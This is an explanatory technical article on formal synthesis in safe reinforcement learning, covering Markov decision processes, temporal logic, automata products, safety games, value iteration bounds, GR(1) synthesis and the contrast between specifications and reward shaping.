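# Formal Synthesis of Policies from Specifications in Safe Reinforcement Learning

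## Learning agents, temporal logic and what a guarantee consists of

Formal synthesis is the automatic construction of a program or controller from a precise statement of what it must do, with a proof that it does so. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. It can be used in environments that nobody can describe exactly, and it has produced strong Go programs and working robot controllers, but it doesn't prove that the agent will behave safely during or after learning. Synthesis can provide that proof, but it requires a mathematical model of the environment and a computation that can become very large. Since the 2010s researchers have combined the two, usually with drones, cars, industrial equipment or mobile robots in mind.

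### The learning problem and the cost of exploring

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀, a finite set of actions A and a transition function P. For each state s and action a, P(s, a) is a probability distribution over next states. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a delivery drone moving on a grid of cells in a southwest wind. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it arrives in cell 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it into cell 5B, where there is a building.

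A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It may give one action for each state or a probability for each action, and it may depend on the current state alone or on the whole history so far. The designer adds a reward R(s, a), a number for each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward received now.

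The agent knows neither P nor R when it starts. It finds out what an action does by taking it, so it cannot always take the action that looks best so far. A common method is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time. The drone's designer may know about the building next to cell 4A, but the agent learns of it by hitting it. If the wind blows the drone off course one time in twenty, the agent will need several collisions to estimate that figure with any accuracy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) point out that exploration that never visits an undesirable state is possible only with knowledge from outside the learning process.

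Training does not necessarily solve the problem. Könighofer and colleagues point out that penalties for unsafe actions may increase safety but do not guarantee it, even once the agent has stopped exploring and acts on its best knowledge. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent on a grid with lava and slippery tiles, where it slipped sideways with probability 0.1. Its reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into the lava. Over five runs, the agent settled at a reasonable average reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. The grid is a toy example, but the result is unsurprising because the agent maximises average reward, and a path close to the lava can still have a high average.

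### Requirements as formulas

An average is poorly suited to expressing a requirement such as "never touch the lava". In formal methods, such a requirement is a condition on a whole run, the sequence of states and actions from the start onwards. The designer picks atomic propositions, simple statements like *crash* or *goal* that are true or false in each state, and labels every state with the ones that are true there. Each run then yields a sequence of labels, and linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing such sequences.

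Besides the ordinary connectives not (¬), and (∧), or (∨) and implies (→), LTL has four main temporal operators. X φ ("next") means that φ holds at the next step. F φ ("eventually") means that φ holds now or at some later step. G φ ("always") means that φ holds now and at every later step. φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds now or at some later step, and that φ holds at every step before it. Only X and U need to be taken as basic, because F φ is equivalent to true U φ, and G φ to ¬F ¬φ.

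| Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| G ¬crash | always not crash |
| F goal | eventually goal |
| ¬customer U parcel | not at the customer until at the parcel |
| G F charger | always eventually charger: the robot comes back to it again and again |
| F G stable | eventually always stable: from some step on, stable for good |
| G (request → F response) | whenever there is a request, a response follows |

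*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists most of these as common patterns for robots: periodic surveillance, convergence, ordering of tasks, and reaction to events.

Longer formulas come from nesting. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank whose inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. With one step per second, the half of the rule that concerns closing is:

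G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The formula requires the valve to stay closed for at least three steps whenever it closes. The part before the arrow picks out a step at which the valve is open and at the next step closed. The part after the arrow requires the valve to be closed for the two steps after that as well. The G in front applies the rule at every step.

A run either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it. A policy in an MDP can produce many runs because transitions are random, so a policy is evaluated by the probability that a run satisfies the formula. A policy might satisfy G ¬crash with probability 0.98, and someone has to decide whether that is high enough.

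Formulas also differ in how a run can violate them. A run violates G ¬crash as soon as a crash happens. The run up to and including that step is a bad prefix, a finite beginning that violates the formula however the run continues. A safety property is a specification for which every violating run has a bad prefix. The valve rule is also a safety property, although no single step shows the violation. Its shortest bad prefix is open, close, open. A liveness property is a specification that has no bad prefix. A robot that has not reached its goal after a million steps may still reach it at the next one, so F goal has no bad prefix.

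A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Könighofer and colleagues count "the drone must reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, since a run in which the drone has not arrived after 30 minutes is a bad prefix. Without a deadline, the distinction matters in practice because a shield, which is a component that blocks or replaces a learner's actions, can prevent bad prefixes, but blocking alone does not make a robot reach its target. A robot that never moves satisfies G ¬crash. Most real tasks therefore combine a safety part with a liveness part.

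### From a formula to an automaton, and on to the product

Whether the valve may open now depends on what it did in the last few seconds, and the water level does not show that. An automaton can record this history. It is a finite machine that reads a run one step at a time and changes state according to what it reads. For the closing rule, five states are enough: open, closed for one step, closed for two steps, closed for three steps or more, and error. If the valve opens after one or two closed steps, the automaton moves to the error state and stays there. A run satisfies the rule exactly when the automaton never enters the error state.

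Liveness requires more than avoiding errors. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-state example for a robot that must visit two offices repeatedly. The automaton cycles through its states as the robot visits the offices, passing the accepting state once per cycle. An algorithm can translate any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton. According to Tumova and colleagues, the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, but in practice it is usually much smaller than that.

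Now take a delivery robot with this specification:

(¬customer U parcel) ∧ F customer ∧ G ¬crash

The robot must not reach the customer before collecting the parcel, must eventually reach the customer, and must never crash. A four-state automaton tracks these requirements. Each row of the table gives the next automaton state for each place the robot may enter.

| Automaton state | parcel room | customer | crash | anywhere else |
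|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting (start) | loaded | failed | failed | waiting |
| loaded | loaded | delivered | failed | loaded |
| delivered | delivered | delivered | failed | delivered |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The accepting state is "delivered". A run satisfies the specification exactly when the automaton gets there and never leaves.

The building is an MDP with four states: hall, parcel room, customer and crash. The robot starts in the hall, where it has three actions. *Fetch* always leads to the parcel room. *Short* passes a staircase and ends at the customer with probability 0.9 and in a crash with probability 0.1. *Long* leads to the customer with probability 0.5 and otherwise back to the hall, because a door on the way is sometimes locked. From the parcel room or the customer, the robot can only return to the hall, and it can never leave the crash state.

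In the hall, the robot should take *fetch* if it has not yet collected the parcel and *long* if it has. A policy that depends only on the four building states cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose that in the hall it takes *long* with probability ε and *fetch* otherwise. The robot may then reach the customer before it has fetched the parcel, and the probability of satisfying the specification is (1 − ε)/(1 − ε/2), or about 0.95 for ε = 0.1. Reducing ε raises this probability, but at ε = 0 the robot moves between the hall and the parcel room forever and the probability drops to 0, so no policy of this kind reaches 1.

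The product of the MDP and the automaton removes the obstacle. Its states are pairs (s, q) of a building state and an automaton state. When the robot takes action a in building state s, the next building state is s′ with probability P(s, a)(s′), as before. The automaton then moves from q to the state q′ that the table gives for s′, so the new pair is (s′, q′). (Tumova and colleagues let the automaton read the state that the robot leaves instead of the one it enters, which only delays the automaton's update by a step.) Ten of the sixteen pairs can occur. Four of these ten contain "failed", and a program can merge them into one.

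The hall now appears several times, as (hall, waiting), (hall, loaded) and so on, and a policy can choose a different action in each. The policy that takes *fetch* in (hall, waiting) and *long* in every other hall pair satisfies the specification with probability 1, because the door will not stay locked forever.

The product is itself an MDP, because the distribution over next pairs depends only on the current pair and the action. The automaton state records everything about the past that can still affect whether the formula is satisfied. A requirement on the robot's history thus becomes a requirement on the current state of the product, namely to reach a pair with "delivered" and avoid every pair with "failed". Planning and learning algorithms for ordinary MDPs can then work on the product.

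An automaton used with an MDP should be deterministic, meaning that it has exactly one next state for each input it reads. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a run if some sequence of choices leads to acceptance, but the right choice may depend on later events, which in an MDP are still a matter of chance. Some formulas, such as F G stable, have no deterministic Büchi automaton. They need an automaton with a richer acceptance condition, such as a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose size Tumova and colleagues give as doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

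### Origins

The idea of deriving a machine from its specification predates the use of temporal logic in computing. In 1962 Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem, which is to construct a digital circuit whose behaviour meets a given logical requirement. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) adapted a system of tense logic to give a single approach to verifying sequential and parallel programs. Ramadge and Wonham's supervisory control theory followed in 1987. Their supervisor watches a plant that generates events by itself. It can disable some events but cannot force any, and it restricts the plant no more than the specification requires. Könighofer and colleagues see shields as an instance of that framework. Researchers combined synthesis with reinforcement learning in the 2010s. Alshiekh and colleagues credit Fu and colleagues with connecting temporal-logic synthesis in MDPs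 to PAC (probably approximately correct) bounds, which hold with a chosen confidence after a bounded number of samples. Wen and colleagues first computed a strategy that allowed several correct actions, then used reinforcement learning to find the best-performing choices among them. Their method did not work with function approximation, which replaces tables with neural networks or similar models, so it could not be applied to complex problems. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues proposed in 2017 does work with function approximation.

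### The parts of a guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as "learning an optimal policy while satisfying a temporal logic safety specification", during both learning and execution. Other authors use "safe" to mean other things. Writing out each guarantee in five parts makes methods easier to compare.

1. The specification. A proof of G ¬crash covers what the label *crash* covers. It is no protection against a drained battery, or against a collision that the designer forgot to label.

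2. The model in which the proof holds. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are always relative to the model. This may be the full MDP or an abstraction, a smaller model that keeps only what matters to the specification. An abstraction may allow more than the real system can do, but never less.

3. The policies covered. Classical synthesis delivers one policy, and the proof concerns that policy alone. A learner changes its policy all the time, so a proof about the final one leaves all the earlier ones uncovered. A shield is there to cover every policy the learner might try. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove this in both directions on their model: every policy that the shield admits is safe, and the shield admits every safe policy.

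4. The time covered. This means training, deployment or both; *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, offers strict guarantees "throughout learning and at test time". It also means the number of steps. A risk of one in a thousand at each step, independent of the others, adds up to a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident in a thousand steps, and to near certainty in the long run. For this reason Könighofer and colleagues often state probabilistic guarantees for a finite horizon, such as the length of a mission or the expected life of a battery.

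5. The probability and the confidence. The probability concerns chance in the environment, such as the wind. The confidence concerns the data, and it comes in when somebody has estimated the model from samples. Take the statement "with 99 per cent confidence, the drone crashes with probability at most 0.05 per mission". The estimation procedure yields a false bound for at most one data set in a hundred, and where the bound is true, up to one mission in twenty may still end in a crash. More data can raise the confidence or tighten the bound, but they do nothing about the wind. The shields that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build from sampled transition probabilities carry a guarantee of this kind.

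The full guarantee for the delivery robot is that, on the four-state model of the building, the policy that fetches the parcel first and then takes the long way satisfies the specification with probability 1 over unlimited time. It covers only that policy in deployment, and it needs no confidence level because the transition probabilities are given. An agent could learn the same policy by trial and error, trying the short way a few dozen times and crashing on about one try in ten, and the guarantee would still be true because it doesn't cover behavior during learning.

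## Computing a correct policy when the model is known

A designer who has a complete model of the environment can compute a policy directly, without learning. There are two standard ways to model the environment's behavior. One treats the environment as an opponent that may do anything the model allows, and the policy must satisfy the specification whatever the opponent does. The other treats the environment as random with known probabilities, and the policy must maximize the probability of satisfying the specification.

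For the delivery robot, the result depends on whether chance or an opponent controls the environment. If chance decides whether the door on the long way is locked, the robot eventually gets through with probability 1. An opponent can keep that door locked forever and can make the robot crash on the short way, so no policy can guarantee delivery against it.

### The environment as an opponent

Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* describes how Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by stating it as a game between the system, which tries to satisfy the specification, and the environment, which tries to violate it. A winning strategy for the system is a correct implementation.

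Safety specifications give the simplest games. The states of the game are those of the product, and some of them are unsafe, for instance because the automaton has reached its error state. In each round the system picks an action, and the environment then picks any next state that the model allows after that action. Probabilities play no part. The system wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system has a strategy that wins against every behaviour of the environment, and a short algorithm computes it:

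1. Let W₀ be the set of all safe states.
2. Delete from Wᵢ every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome outside Wᵢ. Call what remains Wᵢ₊₁.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing. The remaining set is the winning region W.

The algorithm must stop, because every round but the last removes at least one of finitely many states. From each removed state, the environment can force the play into an unsafe state within a bounded number of rounds. In each remaining state, the system has at least one action whose outcomes all lie in W. A strategy that always takes such an action is correct because the play starts in W, each step keeps it in W, and W contains only safe states (*Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications*, 2016). *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) computes the same region by starting with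 the unsafe states and repeatedly adding states from which the environment can force the play into the set built so far. The states left over form W. According to Finkbeiner, the running time is linear in the size of the game graph.

The hot-water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues is small enough to solve by hand. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and a closed valve lets in nothing. Users draw between 0 and 1 litre a second. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The safety automaton encodes the condition that the level stays between 1 and 99 litres.

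The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre a second when it is closed. To do the calculation by hand, we restrict the level to whole litres. A game state then consists of the level, whether the valve is open or closed, and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more. The algorithm deletes the following states.

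| Round | Near the bottom | Near the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 litre, closed for one or two seconds | 98 or 99 litres, open for one or two seconds |
| 2 | 2 litres, closed for one second | 96 or 97 litres, open for one second |
| 3 | none | none |

If the tank holds 1 litre and the valve closed only a second ago, the valve rule requires the valve to stay closed for another second, during which the tank may run dry. At 2 litres with the same valve state, nothing can go wrong immediately, but another second may leave the tank at 1 litre with the valve closed for two seconds, a state already deleted in round 1. The same reasoning applies at the top of the tank, in steps of 2 litres.

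The limits on the valve follow from these deletions. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, in which the level can rise by 3 × 2 = 6 litres. From 93 litres it can reach 99, so the controller may open the valve at 93 litres but not above. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, in which the level can fall by 3 litres. From 4 litres it can drop to 1, so the tank must hold at least 4 litres before the controller closes the valve. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two thresholds.

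Their game has 602 states. Of these, 600 combine one of 100 water levels, in one-litre bands, with one of six valve histories. Another state collects all violations, and the last is a "paradise state" for observations that contradict the model of the tank, such as a level that jumps by ten litres in a second. The system wins in the paradise state because the guarantee covers only tanks that behave as the model allows. Most states are winning, but a wrong action in a winning state can lead to a losing one. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a level of 3 with a valve that has been open long enough to close. If it closes, the level may fall to 2, then to 1, and then too low, before the controller is allowed to open the valve again. The tank may survive if nobody draws water, but this is not guaranteed, so the controller must keep the valve open.

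Alshiekh and colleagues call this planning ahead "the true power of synthesis". A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so a monitor that reacts only to a violation would react too late. In the tank example, the figures of 4 and 93 litres follow from the flows and the valve rule, and neither appears in the specification.

The algorithm can also delete every state. This happens for a 7-litre tank with the same flows and valve rule. When the tank holds 1 litre and the valve is closed, opening the valve may add 6 litres and make the tank overflow, while leaving it closed for another second may empty it. The deletions spread until no state is left, so no controller can keep this tank safe. With 8 litres, a controller exists. An empty winning region shows the designer, before anything is built, that the requirements conflict. Tumova and colleagues list several remedies: weaken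 the specification, add assumptions about the environment, give the robot new skills, or accept the smallest possible violation.

### The environment as a source of chance

For safety properties, replacing the opponent with chance does not change the winning region. Any violation occurs after finitely many steps, so a policy that can lead to one does so with positive probability. The winning region therefore consists of exactly the states where the minimum risk is 0. Probabilities become useful when the start state lies outside that region and some risk is unavoidable, or when the specification has a liveness part, as with the locked door.

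Suppose that an inspection robot must return to its charger again and again and must never crash:

G F charger ∧ G ¬crash

It moves in a building with the following transitions.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| yard (start) | ramp | yard 0.8, hall 0.15, crash 0.05 |
| yard | stairs | hall 0.6, cellar 0.4 |
| hall | corridor | charger 1 |
| hall | shortcut | charger 0.9, crash 0.1 |
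| charger | back | hall 1 |
| cellar | circle | cellar 1 |
| crash | wait | crash 1 |

The ramp is slippery, and the robot usually slides back into the yard. The cellar is safe but has no charger and no way out. In this example, the current state shows everything the automaton would record, so the product has the same states as the building.

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) gives the standard algorithm for such problems, which is to build the product, find its accepting end components, and compute the probability of reaching them. *Optimal control in Markov decision processes via distributed optimization* (2015) defines an end component as a non-empty set of states together with some permitted actions for each of them. No permitted action can lead out of the set, and the permitted actions connect every state in the set to every other. The agent can therefore stay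 in this part of the MDP forever and keep visiting every state in it.

The building has three of them. The first consists of the hall and the charger, with the actions *corridor* and *back*. It excludes the action *shortcut* because that action may lead to a crash. The other two are the cellar and the crash state, each on its own. Only the first is accepting, because it is the only one in which the robot can reach the charger infinitely often without crashing.

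The acceptance condition of a Rabin automaton is a list of pairs of state sets (M₁, N₁), …, (M_d, N_d). A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits Mᵢ infinitely often and Nᵢ only finitely often. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014) calls an end component winning if, for some i, it contains a state of Mᵢ and no state of Nᵢ. For each i, a program can find such components by removing the states of Nᵢ from the product and searching the rest.

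Reaching an accepting end component is enough to satisfy the formula. As *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) explains, an agent inside one can visit the required states infinitely often and never visit the forbidden ones again. It does this by repeatedly taking each of the permitted actions. Conversely, under any policy, the states and actions that recur forever in a run form an end component with probability 1. A run that never settles in an accepting end component therefore satisfies the formula with probability 0. So the greatest probability of satisfying an LTL formula equals the greatest probability of reaching an accepting end component of the product.

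Value iteration answers that question. It gives each state s a value V(s), which is 1 in accepting end components and 0 in states from which the agent cannot reach one. All other values start at 0, and the program repeatedly replaces them by

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s, a)(s′) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Here only the yard needs calculation. In the first round the ramp gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.15 = 0.15 and the stairs give 0.6, so the value becomes 0.6. In the second round the ramp gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.63 and overtakes the stairs. The next values are 0.654 and 0.673, and the limit is the solution of x = 0.8x + 0.15, which is 0.75. The best policy keeps trying the ramp until the robot reaches the hall, and then alternates between hall and charger.

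This policy also crashes with probability 0.25. The stairs never lead to a crash but end in the cellar with probability 0.4, and both endings count equally as violations of the formula. A designer who considers a crash worse than a stranded robot has to state this preference, for instance by ranking the two parts of the specification. The model checker Storm can handle such ranked objectives, according to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*. If G ¬crash is ranked first, the best policy takes the stairs, never crashes, and satisfies the liveness part with probability 0.6.

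### Why a proof of safety needs an upper bound

After k rounds, value iteration has computed the best probability of success within k steps. The true value has no time limit, so it is at least as high. Stopping early is therefore harmless for a success probability. If the program stops at 0.673, the best policy succeeds with probability at least 0.673. For a risk, however, stopping early can give a number that is too low, which makes the system look safer than it is.

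If the stairs are closed for repairs, the ramp is the only way out of the yard, and the risk r of a crash satisfies r = 0.8r + 0.05, so r = 0.25. Value iteration from 0 gives 0.05, 0.09, 0.122 and 0.148 in its first four rounds. A program that stops as soon as a round changes the value by less than 0.03 will report 0.148. If the specification allows a risk of up to 0.2, the designer will wrongly conclude that the robot meets it.

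A smaller tolerance reduces the error but does not guarantee a bound on it. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) gives a five-state MDP with a true value of 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.05, value iteration stops at 0.42, an error larger than the tolerance. Most probabilistic model checkers use a default tolerance of one in a million, which Hartmanns and Kaminski point out has "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error. Still, the result is close enough on most case studies. Researchers first demonstrated the problem on examples built for the purpose, but later found it in benchmarks and real case studies too.

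What a safety proof needs is an upper bound, and checking one is easy. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses an inductive upper bound: a function β with values between 0 and 1, equal to 1 in unsafe states, such that in every other state s

min over a of Σ P(s, a)(s′) · β(s′) ≤ β(s)

For the yard, β = 0.26 is a valid bound because one update gives 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.05 = 0.258, which is not above 0.26. The value 0.2 fails this check because one update raises it to 0.21. Induction shows that any β that passes the check bounds the least risk. The least risk over zero steps is at most β. If the least risk over k steps is at most β everywhere, then the least risk over k + 1 steps is at most the result of applying one update to β, which is at most β. The bound therefore holds for any number of steps and in the limit.

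There are several ways to find a good β:

- Interval iteration runs a second value iteration that starts from 1 and comes down. In the yard the upper value goes 1, 0.85, 0.73, 0.634 and so on, and the gap to the lower value shrinks by a fifth in each round. After 18 rounds it is below 0.02.
- *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) derives upper bounds while it runs. Hartmanns and Kaminski credit it with larger improvements per round than interval iteration.
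- Optimistic value iteration, which Hartmanns and Kaminski propose, runs the ordinary method first and then guesses. In their example it stops at 0.42 and tests 0.47 as an upper bound. The next round raises this to 0.476, so the guess fails and the program continues with a smaller tolerance. A later guess of 0.524 falls to 0.519, and this proves that the true value is at most 0.519.

Iterating from above can also fail when the aim is to maximise a probability. Suppose a robot can walk back and forth between two rooms without ever reaching its goal. If both rooms start with the value 1, each keeps it because the other has it. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that on general MDPs the upper value can stay at 1 forever in this way. The two rooms form an end component, and the usual remedy is to merge each end component into a single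 state that keeps only the exits. When the aim is to minimise risk, a step that needs less computation suffices. A graph search finds the states from which the agent can avoid all unsafe states for certain, and the program sets their risk to 0. Optimistic value iteration needs neither step, since any bound that passes the inductive test is valid.

Linear programming can compute the least risk in polynomial time without such iterations, but *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls it inefficient in practice. The paper also finds that none of the three iterative methods is clearly the fastest.

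### What synthesis costs

Solving a safety game takes time linear in the size of the product, and linear programming finds the minimum risk in polynomial time. These methods become difficult to use when the product is large, which happens for two reasons.

One is the formula, whose deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the formula's length n. Finkbeiner traces one exponential to the translation into a Büchi automaton and the other to making it deterministic. When n is 10, 2^(2ⁿ) has 309 digits. At the end of the 1980s, Pnueli and Rosner established this doubly exponential complexity for synthesis from LTL. No algorithm can avoid it in the worst case, because the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable in doubly exponential time. Checking a finished system against an LTL formula is much easier, needing only polynomial memory. Bloem, Jobstmann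 and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, recall that the result gave synthesis a reputation as "hopelessly intractable" and discouraged many practitioners from trying it on sizeable systems.

Their answer is a fragment of LTL called GR(1), for generalised reactivity of rank 1. At its core are formulas of the form

(G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₙ)

in which each pᵢ and qⱼ is a condition on a single state. The conditions on the left are assumptions about the environment, and those on the right are guarantees that the system must provide. Designers can add initial conditions and rules about single steps for both sides. One of their examples is a lift. A pressed button stays pressed until the lift arrives, the lift moves at most one floor at a time, it eventually serves every request, and it returns to the first floor when there are none.

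Assumptions can also handle the locked door without probabilities. The GR(1) formula "if the door is unlocked again and again, the robot visits the office again and again" excludes an opponent who keeps the door locked forever. Such formulas must be worded carefully because an implication is also true when its left side is false. If the robot can block the door itself, it can satisfy the formula by doing so and never visit the office.

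The algorithm builds on one operation, which finds all states from which the system can force the play into a given set in one step. For the first guarantee, it collects the states from which the system can either force a visit to q₁ in finitely many steps or keep some assumption pᵢ false for good. It does the same for the other guarantees. Each visit must end in a state from which the system can go on to the next guarantee, returning to the first after the last. The algorithm discards states that fail this test and repeats the calculation until nothing changes. With N states, the algorithm of Bloem and colleagues needs on the order of m·n·N² of these operations. It avoids both exponential steps of the translation because the user writes the specification in an already deterministic form.

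GR(1) cannot express some specifications, such as several separate requirements of the form "if this client asks infinitely often, it gets an answer infinitely often", because it puts all assumptions together on one side of a single implication. Bloem and colleagues argue that many real specifications split naturally into assumptions and guarantees. They support this with two hardware designs of modest size, a buffer from IBM and the arbiter of the AMBA bus, which decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications* (2022) lists robotics among the later applications.

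The environment model is the other source of difficulty, and restricting specifications to a fragment of LTL does not remove it. A state fixes the value of every variable, so the number of states multiplies with each variable added, a problem known as state explosion. One tank has 600 combinations of level and valve history. Two tanks under a joint specification have 360,000, and three have 216 million. Symbolic methods help by using compact descriptions of sets of states instead of listing each state, but how compact the descriptions stay depends on the problem. Tumova and colleagues mention planning over a limited horizon that moves along with the robot, and searching only a sample of the product. Often, such a method may fail to find a policy even when one exists.

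### What learning can add

Synthesis needs a stated objective, and often part of it is unknown. The tank controller is meant to save energy, but in the example of Alshiekh and colleagues, nobody knows how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. At any level from 4 to 93 litres, the winning region lets the controller keep or change a setting once it has lasted three seconds. All of these choices are safe, but some use less energy than others. A learner can find out which by measuring consumption, while a shield built from the winning region keeps it from emptying or flooding the tank.

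Unknown dynamics are a harder problem for the random model than for the game against an opponent. Value iteration needs every transition probability, and the bound of 0.26 for the yard cannot be trusted if the ramp is more slippery than modeled. The game for the tank needs only the limits on the flows, and its controller is safe for every pattern of hot-water use within those limits, including unmeasured ones. But the controller must allow for three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow, however rare that may be. A learner can improve its estimates from experience, although it meanwhile acts on a model that may be wrong.

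Learning also scales better to large state spaces. Reinforcement learning with neural networks does not list the states, so the energy-saving controller could take in the water temperature, the hour and the price of electricity. Synthesis over all these variables would soon become impossible, but synthesis can leave them out. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that the amount of computation their construction needs depends on the specification and a very abstract model, not on parts of the system that are irrelevant to safety. The game for the tank would still have 602 states, because the price of electricity does not change how fast water can flow through the valve.

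## How a specification differs from a shaped reward and from a cost constraint

Synthesis starts from a formula, but designers in reinforcement learning more often express safety requirements as numbers, either by changing the reward or by limiting an expected cost. These approaches can lead to different behaviour even on a very small problem.

A delivery robot chooses between two routes. The long route earns no reward and never ends in a crash. The shortcut earns a reward of 1 as soon as the robot enters it and ends in a crash with probability p, which is small but otherwise unknown. Each run is one trip.

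- A specification, here G ¬crash, must hold with a stated probability. If that probability is 1, the robot has to take the long way for every p above 0. The designer needs to know only that a crash is possible.
- A shaped reward is the original reward plus an extra term, R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a) + F(s, a, s′). The agent maximises the new expected return, and every action remains open to it.
- A cost constraint leaves the reward alone and adds a second quantity, here a cost of 1 for a crash. The agent maximises expected reward among the policies whose expected total cost is at most a bound d.

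*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rewards that define the task from rewards that act as "bread crumbs" and help the agent learn it faster. The term "shaping" is used both for adding a penalty, which changes the task, and for potential-based shaping, which only helps the agent learn faster.

### Shaping that leaves the optimal policies unchanged

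An agent that is rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so designers add small rewards for progress. The agent may then collect these rewards without ever reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper that solved the problem, gives an example in which each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. The designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction, so a move forward now yields 2 and a move back yields −1. An agent that keeps going forward and back gains 1 per round trip. Without discounting, it does best by never arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm met the same problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

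Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and uses the shaping term

F(s, a, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that every optimal policy for R + F is also optimal for R, and vice versa. A short calculation shows why. Over a run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted shaping terms add up to

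(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The shaping therefore changes the return of every run from s₀ by the same amount, whatever the agent does. It follows that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. In the bicycle example, a potential that rises by 3 per step towards the goal adds 3 to each move forward and takes 3 from each move back, so going back and forth no longer pays.

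The potential-based form is also necessary. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that, unless the designer knows more about the MDP, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive constant may make a suboptimal policy optimal under the new reward. Potential-based shaping can make learning much easier. If Φ(s) equals the best return obtainable from s, all optimal values become 0 and learning is easy. The designer does not know these returns but can guess at them. On a grid where moves succeed with probability 0.8, Ng and his co-authors set Φ(s) to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and they report substantial reductions in learning time.

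The theorem also means that potential-based shaping cannot impose a prohibition. Suppose the designer gives the crash state a potential of −1,000, hoping to keep the robot out of the shortcut, and gives the hall a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, a crash brings a shaping reward of −990. But the wrecked robot stays in the crash state, and at every later step it receives 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10. The discounted sum of these payments is 990, so the robot gets the whole penalty back and the shortcut is as attractive as before. (If the program ends the run at the crash and never makes these payments, the shaping term is no longer potential-based and works as an ordinary penalty.)

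### Penalties and the unknown risk

A large enough penalty changes the optimum. If the shortcut causes a crash with probability p and the designer subtracts C for each crash, the shortcut is worth 1 − pC on average, and the robot prefers the long way only when C is greater than 1/p. The penalty must exceed 100 at a crash risk of 1 per cent, 1,000 at 0.1 per cent and 10,000 at 0.01 per cent. The required penalty therefore depends on the crash probability, which is unknown.

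This is not an objection if the harm of a crash can be measured in reward. If a crash is as bad for the operator as losing 500 units of reward, then a penalty of 500 is correct, and so is the robot's decision to take the shortcut at a 0.1 per cent risk. But the harm of violating many requirements can't be measured this way. Abel and colleagues quote Littman and co-authors as saying that "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall" is challenging, and it is harder still to put one on an injury.

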